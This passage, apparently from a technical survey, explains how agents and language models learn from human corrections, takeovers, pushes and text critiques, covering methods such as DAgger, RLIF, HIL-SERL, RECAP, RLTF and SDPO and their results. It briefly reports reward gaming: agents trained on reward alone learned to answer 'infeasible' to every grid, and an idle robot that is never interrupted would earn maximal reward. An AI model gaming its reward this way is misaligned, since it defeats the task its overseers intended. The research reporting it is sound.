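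The expert can share control during the early rounds so that a poor first policy doesn't waste time in states a better one would never reach. In practice, giving the learned policy full control after the first round often works best.

In the letter example, the agent will eventually write a B by mistake and then see B as its last letter. The expert labels that state with an A, so copying the last letter no longer fits the training data. If the retrained agent still makes one mistake in 1,000 letters, but now does so regardless of the last letter, it gets on average 0.1 letters wrong in a row of 100 and 0.2 in a row of 200.

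More generally, a policy that differs from the expert with probability ε in the states that it reaches *itself* satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The guarantee for DAgger has the same form plus a constant, and it depends on several conditions:

- Mistakes must be recoverable. An expert can steer a car back from the verge within a few steps, so u stays small. If a robot drops a glass, no expert can undo it. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.
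- Some policy of the kind being trained must be able to imitate the expert well across all the collected states, or ε will be large.
- The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited attempts in each round.
- The training loss must be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which is not generally true of neural networks.

The guarantee also applies to the best policy from all the rounds, which may not be the last. In experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game, where the expert was a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program. The same reasoning later supported training language models on their own attempts with feedback from a teacher.

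Step 3 is awkward for people because the expert has to give the right steering angle for a car they aren't driving. A variant called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the expert take over when things go wrong, and adds only the expert's actions to the training data.

### What a push reveals about the goal

DAgger uses corrections to teach actions, but a correction can also reveal what the supervisor wants. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) consider a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table, so a person pushes the arm down. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance and raises the mug again as soon as the person lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot is pursuing the wrong goal.

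Their robot scores a path by adding up features of it, such as height above the table, each multiplied by a weight. When somebody pushes, the robot works out what the rest of its path would look like if the push bent it smoothly, and takes this as the path the person wanted. It then updates its weights:

θ_new = θ_old + α · (Φ(changed path) − Φ(original path))

Φ lists the feature totals along a path, θ lists the weights, and α sets how much the weights change in each update. The robot plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task. It repeats the update for as long as the person keeps pushing.

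For example, the two features might be the mug's height above the table and its closeness to a laptop. The robot starts with a weight of 0 on height and −1 on closeness, so it ignores height and avoids the laptop. Its path has a height total of 8 and a closeness total of 3. A push lowers the height total to 4, but the person's hand also drifts sideways, which raises the closeness total to 4. The difference is (−4, +1), so with α = 0.1 the weights become −0.4 on height and −0.9 on closeness.

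Under the old weights, the original path and a low path that stays clear of the laptop (height 4, closeness 3) both scored −3. Under the new weights, the original path scores −5.9, the pushed path −5.2 and the low, clear path −4.3. The robot can therefore lower the mug without copying the sideways drift. But the update also slightly reduced the penalty for being close to the laptop, which the person did not intend. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) addresses this by estimating which single feature the person most likely meant to change and updating only that weight. In the example, the height weight would still move to −0.4 and the closeness weight would stay at −1.

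Treating a push as a comparison helps because the original and corrected paths differ in only a few ways, whereas two separate attempts may differ in dozens. But the method needs a list of relevant features in advance. If the person pushed the mug down to keep steam away from a smoke detector, but the list contains only height and closeness to the laptop, the robot will attribute the push to those features.

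Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm in three tasks, in which it had to keep a cup upright, stay close to a table and avoid a laptop. Participants saw the desired behaviour, then had to get the arm to do it with as little pushing as possible. On all three tasks, they spent less time and effort correcting the learning robot than correcting one that returned to its original path. The researchers chose the goals, so the study shows only that people can convey a known goal through pushes when the robot's features already cover it.

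### Learning from the decision to take over

Supervisors often notice a mistake without knowing how best to correct it. A safety driver who realises too late that a car is about to crash will slam on the brakes. An agent that imitates the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have slowed down much earlier.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use the supervisor's takeovers as the signal in *RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback). The action just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Through reinforcement learning, the agent then learns which earlier actions tend to lead to takeovers. With a discount of γ = 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover 20 steps later has a value of about −0.82, while one that never leads to a takeover has a value of 0. The training data also includes the supervisor's actions as experience,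 but the agent doesn't have to copy them.

To test this, Luo and colleagues built simulated supervisors, each with a policy for acting and a separate estimate of how good each action was. They could make the policy as bad as they liked. The supervisor nearly always took over when it estimated that its own action was better than the agent's by a large enough margin. The table gives the results for the weakest supervisor on each task, on a scale where a strong reference expert scores 100.

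| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robotic hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

When supervisors timed their takeovers sensibly, the agents they trained far surpassed them. Random timing removed most of that benefit on the first two tasks. On the pen task with a strong supervisor, RLIF with random timing scored 43, while the imitation method HG-DAgger scored 73, so imitation is the better choice when the supervisor acts well but intervenes at random times. The policies also got worse as Luo and colleagues made the supervisor's estimate less accurate.

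Their theoretical analysis reaches a similar conclusion. The limit on how far DAgger can fall short depends on how well the supervisor acts, while the limit for RLIF depends on the better of two policies, the one the supervisor follows and the one that informs the decision to take over. The RLIF limit holds only if takeovers are based on that second policy, as the simulated ones were by design.

There is less evidence from human supervisors. With an expert user supervising, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, reaching 100% success in six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets. The arm also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. Supervisors have to interrupt a robot when it wastes time as well as when it makes mistakes, because a robot that stands still and is never interrupted gets the highest possible reward.

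### Corrections in recent robot systems

RLIF uses no task reward, but current systems often combine corrections with one. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system, HIL-SERL. The operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples for a small image classifier that recognises whether the task is done, and its output serves as an outcome reward. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and watches the robot practise, taking over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong.

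The system stores demonstrations and corrections in one collection and the robot's practice, including the corrections, in another. Each training batch draws half its examples from each collection, so human actions remain a large share of the training data even when they make up little of the practice. The outcome reward allows the robot to improve on those actions.

HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, including inserting computer parts, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for nearly all of them and 6 hours for fitting a timing belt. Policies that learned by imitation averaged 49.7%, and they took 9.6 seconds per attempt where HIL-SERL took 5.4. On most tasks, the imitation policies had the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of corrections. Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the system on three tasks, with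 these success rates:

| Training | Inserting a memory card | Assembling a car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | 29% | 41% | 46%, from demonstrations only |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The dashboard result is the best evidence here for correcting agents in the situations they reach, because nearly ten times as many demonstrations did not make up for the lack of corrections. But the robot did not need corrections to learn flipping. People also can't usefully correct a whip in mid-stroke, so the robot learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. Corrections seem to matter most on tasks where the robot has to keep reacting to small errors.

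Larger models make this kind of training harder. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce motor commands. The most advanced of these generate movements in a way that makes the probability of an action hard to calculate, and standard policy-gradient methods need that probability. In *π∗0.6*, named after the resulting model, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) get around this with a method called RECAP:

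1. The robot attempts the task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second model, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The system uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, and labels the action "positive" or "negative". A typical threshold makes about 40% of the robot's own attempts positive. Every human correction counts as positive, whatever the estimate.
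4. The policy learns to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. In use, it always receives the label "positive".

The last step lets the policy learn from failed attempts without repeating them. Amin and colleagues collected 414 attempts at making espresso without corrections and 429 with them, and 450 attempts at folding varied laundry without corrections and 287 with them. On both tasks, adding this experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and the robot once made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

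None of the main comparisons removes only the corrections, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from them. On the simpler task of folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each raised successes per hour by 50% without any corrections. Operators gave none partly because the robot had become almost as fast as they were. Amin and colleagues see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot options it would not have found, while the robot improves its speed and fine detail through its own practice.

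*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops and keeps the rule that corrections are always positive. *SimPT* (2026), by Wang, Ye and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan, refines RECAP by smoothing the value function's predictions. This raised success from 76.5% to 79.4% in simulation, and from 72% to 96% on a real robot that plugged in network cables, with human corrections, though the real-robot test covered only 25 scenarios.

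### Skill, attention and timing

A correction can be partly a demonstration. An operator who takes over and finishes the job needs the same skill as for any other demonstration, and the recording differs only in where it starts. That difference matters because the agent's behaviour determined the starting point, and the letter and dashboard examples depend on it. The skill required also varies by method. DAgger requires the supervisor to give the right action in every state the agent reaches, while a push requires only the right direction and RLIF only a sensible moment to take over. Methods that require less of the supervisor need something else instead, such as a good list of features or many more attempts.

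The second drawback is that intervening requires an operator's constant attention. As HIL-SERL's robots improved, the share of time under human control fell to zero, but the operator still had to watch because nobody could know in advance when the robot would need help. Training also ties up physical robots, and *HIL-UMI* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to collect corrections from many people in many places at once.

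Researchers are therefore trying to automate the supervisor. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% less human intervention than HIL-SERL on five real tasks and an 8.6% higher average success rate, though each task had only 20 test attempts. *SimPT* goes further by generating the corrections in simulation, where recovery attempts succeeded 98.9% of the time. This makes it easy to compare training methods, but someone has to build a simulation of each task first.

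Poor takeovers can mislead the agent. If an operator reacts late, HG-DAgger records the rescue but not the mistakes that made it necessary. In HIL-SERL, frequent long rescues inflate the robot's value estimates for the states before a takeover, because the operator achieved the successes that followed. Luo and colleagues found that short, specific corrections worked better, and they advise against repeatedly controlling the robot until the task succeeds, especially early in training.

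RECAP treats every correction as positive, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge is justified only if operators always act well. They also say that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts can't keep the quality consistent. *ROVE* (2026) challenges RECAP's rule for humanoid robots with dexterous hands. When a person takes control of such a robot, their hands rarely match its current pose, so the first movements are adjustments. *ROVE* treats takeovers as data of mixed quality and trains a value function to separate real recoveries from this noise.

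*Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) combines imperfect human corrections with an approximate reward, such as a penalty for crashing. The two signals tend to be wrong in different situations, so a human can correct behaviour that the reward wrongly encourages, and the reward can reduce the effect of a bad correction. They can't correct each other when both are wrong in the same way, for example when the operator overlooks a hazard that the reward doesn't penalise.

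Supervisors with better timing and steadier hands would still not be telling the agent why they corrected it. The person who pushed the mug down and slightly towards the laptop could not show which of the two changes was deliberate. Saying "lower, but avoid the laptop" would have made that clear.

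## Explaining mistakes in language

People usually teach one another by talking, through praise, complaints, orders and explanations. Someone who can't do a task can often still say what went wrong. A remark can also describe actions that the agent hasn't tried, which a reward cannot. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent in a grid that should go right and up to reach a blue key. A low reward shows only that the agent's current position is poor, while the words "right and up" give it the direction to move.

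*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places text feedback between rewards and demonstrations. Such feedback can locate an error, name a broken rule or suggest a fix, without anyone having to write a whole solution. Much of it already exists, since users criticise chatbots' answers and compilers print error messages.

The hard part is turning a remark about a mistake into a reward, a target or an input that the agent can use, and methods differ in how they do this.

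### Inferring a reward from a remark

Suppose a household robot recharges in the kitchen, and its owner says, "You should have gone to the living room." *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) treats such a remark as evidence about what the owner wants, much as Bajcsy and colleagues treated a push. Its learner also scores behaviour by a weighted sum of features. It starts with a weight of 0 on every feature and considerable uncertainty (a variance of 25).

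The learner extracts two things from each remark. The sentiment, ζ, measures how positive the remark is. The target, f, lists the features that the remark is about, and depends on the kind of remark:

- An evaluative remark, such as "Great job", is about what the learner just did, so f lists the features of its last attempt.
- An imperative remark, such as the one about the living room, is about something the learner should have done, so f lists the features of that action.
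- A descriptive remark, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", names the features directly.

The learner then assumes that the sentiment reflects the reward of the target, plus some noise, and updates the weights w by Bayes' rule:

ζ = f · w + noise

The remark about the living room contains no praise, so a sentiment program may well score it as 0, and a learner that takes it literally would not raise any weight. Sumers and colleagues therefore also built a "pragmatic" learner. It treats neutral sentiment as mild approval (ζ = 15), because people tend to mention what they want. It also lowers the weights of features the remark leaves out, on the assumption that people mention what matters.

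Leaving that second adjustment aside, the remark raises the weight on "in the living room" from 0 to 14.7. If the charger in the living room also stands by a window, the target covers both features and both weights rise to 14.4, because the owner could care about either one. If the owner later complains about the window (ζ = −15), its weight falls to about −14 and the living room's rises to about 41, because the living room now has to account for the earlier approval. The scale is arbitrary, but the example shows how a second remark can resolve the ambiguity of the first.

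Sumers and colleagues paired 208 online workers in a ten-round game to see how people teach when nobody tells them what form their feedback should take. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around coloured shapes with hidden values. The teacher could see the values and sent chat messages afterwards. Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in only 6%. Teachers tended to describe at first and switch to praise or criticism as the learner improved.

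This weakens the claim that language carries more information per label than a score, because much of what people naturally say is a score in words. Descriptive remarks did carry more information. The pragmatic learner averaged 58% of the highest possible score on a separate set of levels when it received only descriptive remarks, compared with 50% for evaluative remarks and 32% for imperative ones.

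With new human teachers in the live game, the pragmatic learner averaged 42.8% and the literal one 34.7%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their score. The pragmatic learner's result depends on word lists the researchers wrote by hand for every colour, shape and corner of the screen. A neural network that learned the meanings from recorded games needed no such lists, but it scored 35.0% and misinterpreted negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

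### Learning what corrections mean

Grounding means connecting words to things and actions in the agent's world. *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) teaches grounding through meta-learning, in which the agent practices on many tasks to learn how to pick up a new one quickly.

In their main test, an agent must find an object in a simulated building with six rooms and carry it to a coloured square. The instruction might be "Move green triangle to green square", but the agent can't see through closed doors and doesn't know which rooms to visit. Training works as follows:

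1. For each training task, the researchers use a reward and ordinary reinforcement learning to produce an expert policy.
2. The agent reads the instruction and attempts the task. The expert labels every state that the agent reaches with the right action, as in DAgger.
3. A program finds the first subgoal that the agent missed and issues it as a correction, such as "Enter the blue room".
4. The agent tries again, with its earlier attempts and all the corrections so far as extra input. The expert labels the new states, and the cycle continues for up to five corrections.
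5. The agent learns to predict the expert's actions from everything it had as input. The whole process then repeats with the improved agent.

The expert heads straight for the right room. The agent can predict the expert's actions only by using the corrections, so it learns what they mean. On a new task, the agent no longer needs the expert or a reward. A teacher gives it the instruction, watches an attempt and says what to fix.

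Before any correction, the agent completed 7% of the subgoals on new tasks. This rose to 46% after one correction, 73% after three, and 82% after five. The share of whole tasks completed would be lower. An agent that received all five subgoals at the start completed 73% of the subgoals, so the corrections did more than supply missing facts. Agents that learned each new task from its reward needed more than 1,000 attempts to reach a similar level, although they eventually did better.

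Co-Reyes and colleagues also varied how informative each correction was. The agent reached 9% with five yes/no remarks, such as "you are in the wrong room", 56% with five compass directions to the next goal, and 82% when the corrections named the next subgoal. Because the task and the number of labels stayed the same, this is unusually direct evidence that an agent can learn more from a more informative label.

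The advantage was smaller on a second task, in which a simulated gripper pushed a block towards a target. Five corrections, such as "Move a little left", raised the average share of the distance covered from 65% to 90%. A version that received only its total reward after each attempt did reasonably well on this task, though it had done poorly in the building. In open space, a score that rises as the block gets closer may give the agent a good deal of information about where to push next.

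A program with a fixed grammar generated the corrections, which Co-Reyes and colleagues call "fake language". The program also knew which rooms held the object and the square. A human teacher would need the same knowledge, but no skill at steering the agent. The agent learned new tasks quickly after practicing on 1,700 others, each of which required a reward and an expert policy.

The agent also did worse when it could see only the latest correction instead of all of them. It tended to forget what it had done and undo its progress, and after five corrections it had completed 63% of the subgoals instead of 82%. Its parameters did not change during a new task, so it had learned how to use corrections but had not learned the task itself.

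### Learning to do without advice

Watkins and colleagues wanted agents that could work alone afterwards, so they divided training into grounding, improvement and evaluation.

During grounding, the agent earns a reward for following simple advice, such as a direction at every step. Learning to head west when told to is much easier than learning to finish a maze. More abstract advice, such as a point to reach or "Open the blue door", covers many steps, and reinforcement learning often grounds it slowly or not at all. The coach therefore guides the agent with simple advice while the system records the abstract advice that would have applied at each moment. A new policy then learns to take the same actions from the abstract advice alone.

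During improvement, the coach advises the agent through a new task. The system records the states and actions without the advice, then trains a separate policy to imitate the recording. During evaluation, that policy does the task without the coach. Watkins and colleagues call this method advice distillation. It works like training on demonstrations, except that the coach gives a few directions and the agent works out the individual actions.

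Watkins and colleagues claim that agents can learn this way with 20 times less human supervision than with reinforcement learning, in puzzles, navigation and robot walking tasks. But the figure comes from one navigation task, Point Maze, in which a dot moves through a maze. It applies to the best form of advice and includes the supervision needed for grounding, divided across four test mazes. By the same measure, advice was eight times as efficient as demonstrations.

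The count treats each piece of advice and each reward as one unit of supervision. The reinforcement learner received a reward at every step, whereas one piece of advice could cover many steps, so this way of counting explains part of the gap. Computing a reward at each step usually takes no human effort once the code exists, though writing the code can take a lot of work. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that counting advice and rewards equally is a strong simplification. The best advice in Point Maze was a pair of coordinates, so the result supports frequent guidance more than it supports language.

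Experiments in BabyAI, a grid world, tested advice that included subgoals in English. Across seven test tasks, agents taught with these subgoals had a higher average success rate on five and a lower one on two than agents taught with the same number of units of demonstrations, but results varied widely between runs. Reinforcement learning did worst on all seven. On a four-legged robot in small mazes, reinforcement learning failed at first but became nearly perfect with more training, while the advised agents stopped improving.

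The trials with human coaches had only two or three coaching sessions per condition, all by researchers at the same university, who coached by clicking on points on a screen. After 30 minutes in BabyAI, the coached agents did slightly worse on average than agents trained on demonstrations. The 20-fold saving therefore fairly summarizes one simulation under one way of counting, but no measurement of human time supports it.

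Grounding can also go wrong without anybody noticing. If the advice "open the door" always comes when a door is in front of the agent, the agent may learn to respond to the door and ignore the words.

### Training language models on revised answers

Sufficiently large language models learn most of this grounding from text before anyone corrects them. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer and colleagues (2022) asked models of different sizes to remove up to three specific words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive ones. Only the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, followed the feedback more than a negligible share of the time. Much smaller models can now use critiques, including the 8-billion-parameter model in Song and colleagues' experiments.

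Scheurer and colleagues then used feedback to improve summaries. The model wrote a summary, a person criticised it, and the model wrote several revised versions. The researchers used an automatic score to choose one revision and trained the model on it as a demonstration, with the original request as input and without the criticism. Training on revised summaries worked better than training on the original ones.

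In 2022 the researchers wrote the feedback themselves. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) used much more varied feedback from many annotators. *Align Anything* (2024) trains a second model to write the feedback, so that the first model can revise its answers without a person commenting on each one.

This approach uses only the revised answers judged good, and it counts them all equally, even if the model could already have answered the request well. Reinforcement learning can also use the failed revisions, but the obvious way of adding critiques to it has a different flaw.

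### Why the second attempt improves and the first barely does

In ordinary multi-turn training, the agent answers, reads a critique and answers again, and training maximises the sum of the rewards for both answers. Suppose the agent writes the sales script with `range(1, 12)`, reads "the loop leaves out December", and writes `range(1, 13)`. The second script passes, so training makes `range(1, 13)` more likely *when that critique is part of the input*. It does not directly make the corrected loop more likely when the next shopkeeper supplies only a request. Training also credits the faulty first script with part of the second script's success.

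Song and colleagues measured the result on Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. After ordinary two-turn training, the agent solved 64% of the puzzles on its second attempt but only 35% on its first. An agent trained on single attempts, with no critiques, solved 37%. On Shortest Path, which asks for a route through a grid, the two-turn agent solved 84% on its second attempt and 38% on its first, and the single-attempt agent also solved 38%. The two-turn agent could use a critique to improve its answer, but training with critiques had not made its first attempts any better.

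The one clear exception was Binary Matrix, which asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero. Two-turn training raised first-attempt success on this task to 95%, compared with 12.5% for single-attempt training. So the improvement can carry over to first attempts, but the objective doesn't require it.

### Learning from the revised answer

Song and colleagues offer two remedies, both under the name RLTF (reinforcement learning from text feedback). The first, self-distillation, trains the agent to give its revised answer straight away. It takes an answer written with the help of the critique and changes the probability of that answer given only the original question:

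Δθ ∝ (r − b) · ∇ log π(revised answer | original question)

Here r is the revised answer's reward, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is a baseline. Training makes a revised answer more likely as a first answer if r is above b, and less likely if r is below b.

A common choice of baseline comes from GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The agent makes several attempts at the same question, and b is their average reward. If b is the average over the *revised* answers, good critiques cause a problem. When all eight revised answers in a group are right, the average is 1, every difference is zero, and the agent learns nothing from them. The same happens when all eight are wrong. If a revised answer is right with probability p, the share of groups with no update is

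p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.9, 43% of the groups are wasted, and at p = 0.99, 92% are. The better the critiques work, the less the agent learns from them, even if it still gets most first attempts wrong.

Song and colleagues use the average over the *first* answers instead. Suppose two of the eight first answers are right, so b = 0.25, and all eight revised answers are right. Each revised answer then has an advantage of 0.75, so the agent learns from all of them. The updates shrink only as the first answers become reliable. In tests on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, this baseline clearly outperformed the usual one, and both outperformed training on successful revisions alone, which is what Scheurer and colleagues had done.

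A second technical problem is that the agent writes its revised answers after reading a critique, but the update trains it to answer without one. The exact statistical correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the answer's probability without the critique to its probability with it. Small differences at each token compound over a long answer. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of more than 10⁶¹. Song and colleagues drop the correction, which biases the update, but training was more stable and gave better results than with limited versions of the correction.

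### Predicting the critique

The other remedy, feedback modelling, trains the agent to write the critique itself. Alongside ordinary two-turn training, the agent learns to predict every token of the critic's comment, given the question and its own answer. The tokens in the original answer are not prediction targets.

Song and colleagues propose that this improves first answers, even though the agent never trains on a corrected one, because the same network writes answers and critiques. To predict "the loop leaves out December", the network has to represent what the loop does and what the task requires, and it can use the same representation when it writes the next loop. The agent can also learn from failed attempts, since each one comes with a critique. With an outcome reward, if only one attempt in 100 succeeds, it takes on the order of 100 attempts to reliably show how to change even one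 aspect of the network.

Mathematical analysis supports this, but only for a simplified policy early in training, on data that doesn't change as the agent learns. An agent trained this way can also criticise and revise its own answers after training. Repeating this for up to five rounds helped in tests, with most of the gain in the first few.

### How much the critiques helped

The table shows the success rates of first answers, with no critique available. For the two writing tests, it shows scores from 1 to 10 assigned by other language models.

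| Test | Before training | Reward only, one attempt | Ordinary two-turn training | Learning from the revised answer | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
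| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The large gains are on puzzles and stories, where the test items closely resemble the training items. On MATH500, the gain over reward-only training is two to four percentage points, or four to eight with a different set of training problems. The AIME has only 30 questions, so three percentage points there amount to about one more correct answer. Song and colleagues also tried Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to improve the agent's prompt without changing its parameters. It did well on stories but barely changed the puzzle scores.

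In Shortest Path, language helped where the reward alone did not. Agents trained only on the reward learned to answer "infeasible" to every grid, which is sometimes correct, and kept doing so. Critiques that pointed out a legal move helped agents stop. Self-distillation worked much less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered.

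But a language model, not a person, wrote all of these critiques. The critic, Qwen3-235B, has about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, Llama-3.1-8B. It received the question and the learner's answer, with instructions to give concrete hints in under 200 words. Two of the three critiques that Song and colleagues print contain the solution. One lists every cell on the route to the destination, and the other corrects the learner's last sum to 56,841, the answer to the problem.

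Feedback like this is close to a demonstration from a stronger model. None of the comparisons trains the learner on the critic's own solutions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from explaining mistakes and how much from passing on answers. The results also don't show that a user who can see the total is wrong, but can't say why, would help nearly as much. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to be noisier and more subjective, and to need filtering. It is also unclear whether model-written critiques are reliable enough to replace real feedback.

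Self-distillation also makes little use of the critique's information about where the mistake is, because it applies the same advantage to every token of the revised answer, as training on an outcome reward does. A model that has read "the loop leaves out December" could instead score each token of the original sales script, and it should give a low score mainly to the `12`.

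## Turning feedback into a target for every token

Supporters of token-level training argue that much of reinforcement learning's inefficiency comes from giving each attempt a single score, because the agent must then fail repeatedly to find out which token was wrong. A teacher model that scores every token of the agent's own attempt could identify that token after one failure.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by an AI company, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, because the player learns only the result of each game and has to guess which moves mattered. Learning from demonstrations is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a beginner rarely reaches. The post recommends a method closer to having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves.

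### Letting a better model grade each token

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. On-policy distillation instead follows DAgger in training the student on situations that it reaches itself:

1. The student answers a question, and the system records the probability that it gave to each token it wrote.
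2. The teacher reads the same answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each of those tokens. It writes nothing itself.
3. The difference between the two log probabilities becomes the token's advantage.
4. A policy-gradient update makes each token more or less likely according to its own advantage.

The advantage of a token is therefore

A = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

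It is negative when the student was more confident than the teacher, and zero when they agree. Averaged over the tokens the student might write, −A equals the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σᵥ p_student(v) · log( p_student(v) / p_teacher(v) )

The sum runs over every possible next token v. Training pushes this quantity towards zero at each position.

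Thinking Machines illustrates the method with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the ice melts. A small student model treated the puzzle as pure arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that began misleading phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the preceding tokens.

Grading is also fast because the teacher can process all the tokens of an answer in parallel, whereas the student has to write them one at a time. The student doesn't have to finish the answer, since each token's score depends only on the text up to that point.

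The technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which Thinking Machines cites, compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. A student model trained on teacher-written answers scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The gap was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where reinforcement learning scored 61.3% and distillation scored 63.3%.

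Thinking Machines then ran its own test with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from 400,000 teacher-written examples and scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. Extrapolating from smaller runs, the company estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million examples to reach the same score, though the trend may not have continued that far. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used 9 times less computation if the examples already existed, and 30 times less if the teacher still had to write them.

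The method needs a teacher that is better than the student, though not necessarily larger. In the company's test, the teacher that worked best had 8 billion parameters, the same as the student, but had already been through the later stages of training. On-policy distillation is therefore a good way to pass on an ability that some model already has, but a developer training the most capable model in its field has no better model to use as a teacher.

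The student must also produce good tokens some of the time, because a teacher that scores only the student's own tokens can't raise the probability of a token the student never samples. Thinking Machines therefore first trains students on material from the relevant field.

### A model that teaches itself from feedback

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) presents Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the same model as student and teacher but gives the teacher more information, instead of relying on a stronger teacher. The student receives only the question. The teacher also receives privileged information, which won't be available when the agent is in use, such as an error message from the student's program or a successful attempt by the student at the same question.

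SDPO doesn't ask the teacher for a corrected answer, which distinguishes it from the methods that train on revised answers. The teacher only rescores the original attempt. The loss adds up the disagreement at every position t:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here x is the question, f is the feedback, and y_<t is the part of the attempt before position t. The teacher's probabilities stay fixed during the update. Otherwise, training could reduce the disagreement by removing the feedback's effect on those probabilities.

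The advantage of any candidate token v is

A(v) = log( π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) )

Suppose the student has written `range(1, ` in the sales script and the feedback is "the total leaves out December". The probabilities for the next token might be as follows.

| Next token | Without the feedback | With the feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `12` | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |
| `13` | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 |
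| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

The first advantage is ln(0.15/0.60), or about −1.39. SDPO makes `12` less likely and `13` more likely, although the student did not write `13`. At tokens that the feedback doesn't affect, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the policy barely changes.

GRPO, the usual baseline, would give every token of the script the same advantage. It also learns nothing when all the attempts in a group fail, whereas SDPO can still learn from the error messages.

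Hübotter and colleagues show this with a real model and a very similar mistake. They asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote a range that included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model rescored its answer with that feedback in its context, but no corrected solution, its scores changed mostly where the range ends.

### Where SDPO's gains came from

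The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition programming problems. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%, up from 27.9% before training. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many attempts.

SDPO uses more information than GRPO and spreads it over more points in each attempt. To separate these two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token advantages into a single number per attempt. This version still beat GRPO, so part of the benefit came from the content of the feedback. Giving each position its own advantages improved the results further.

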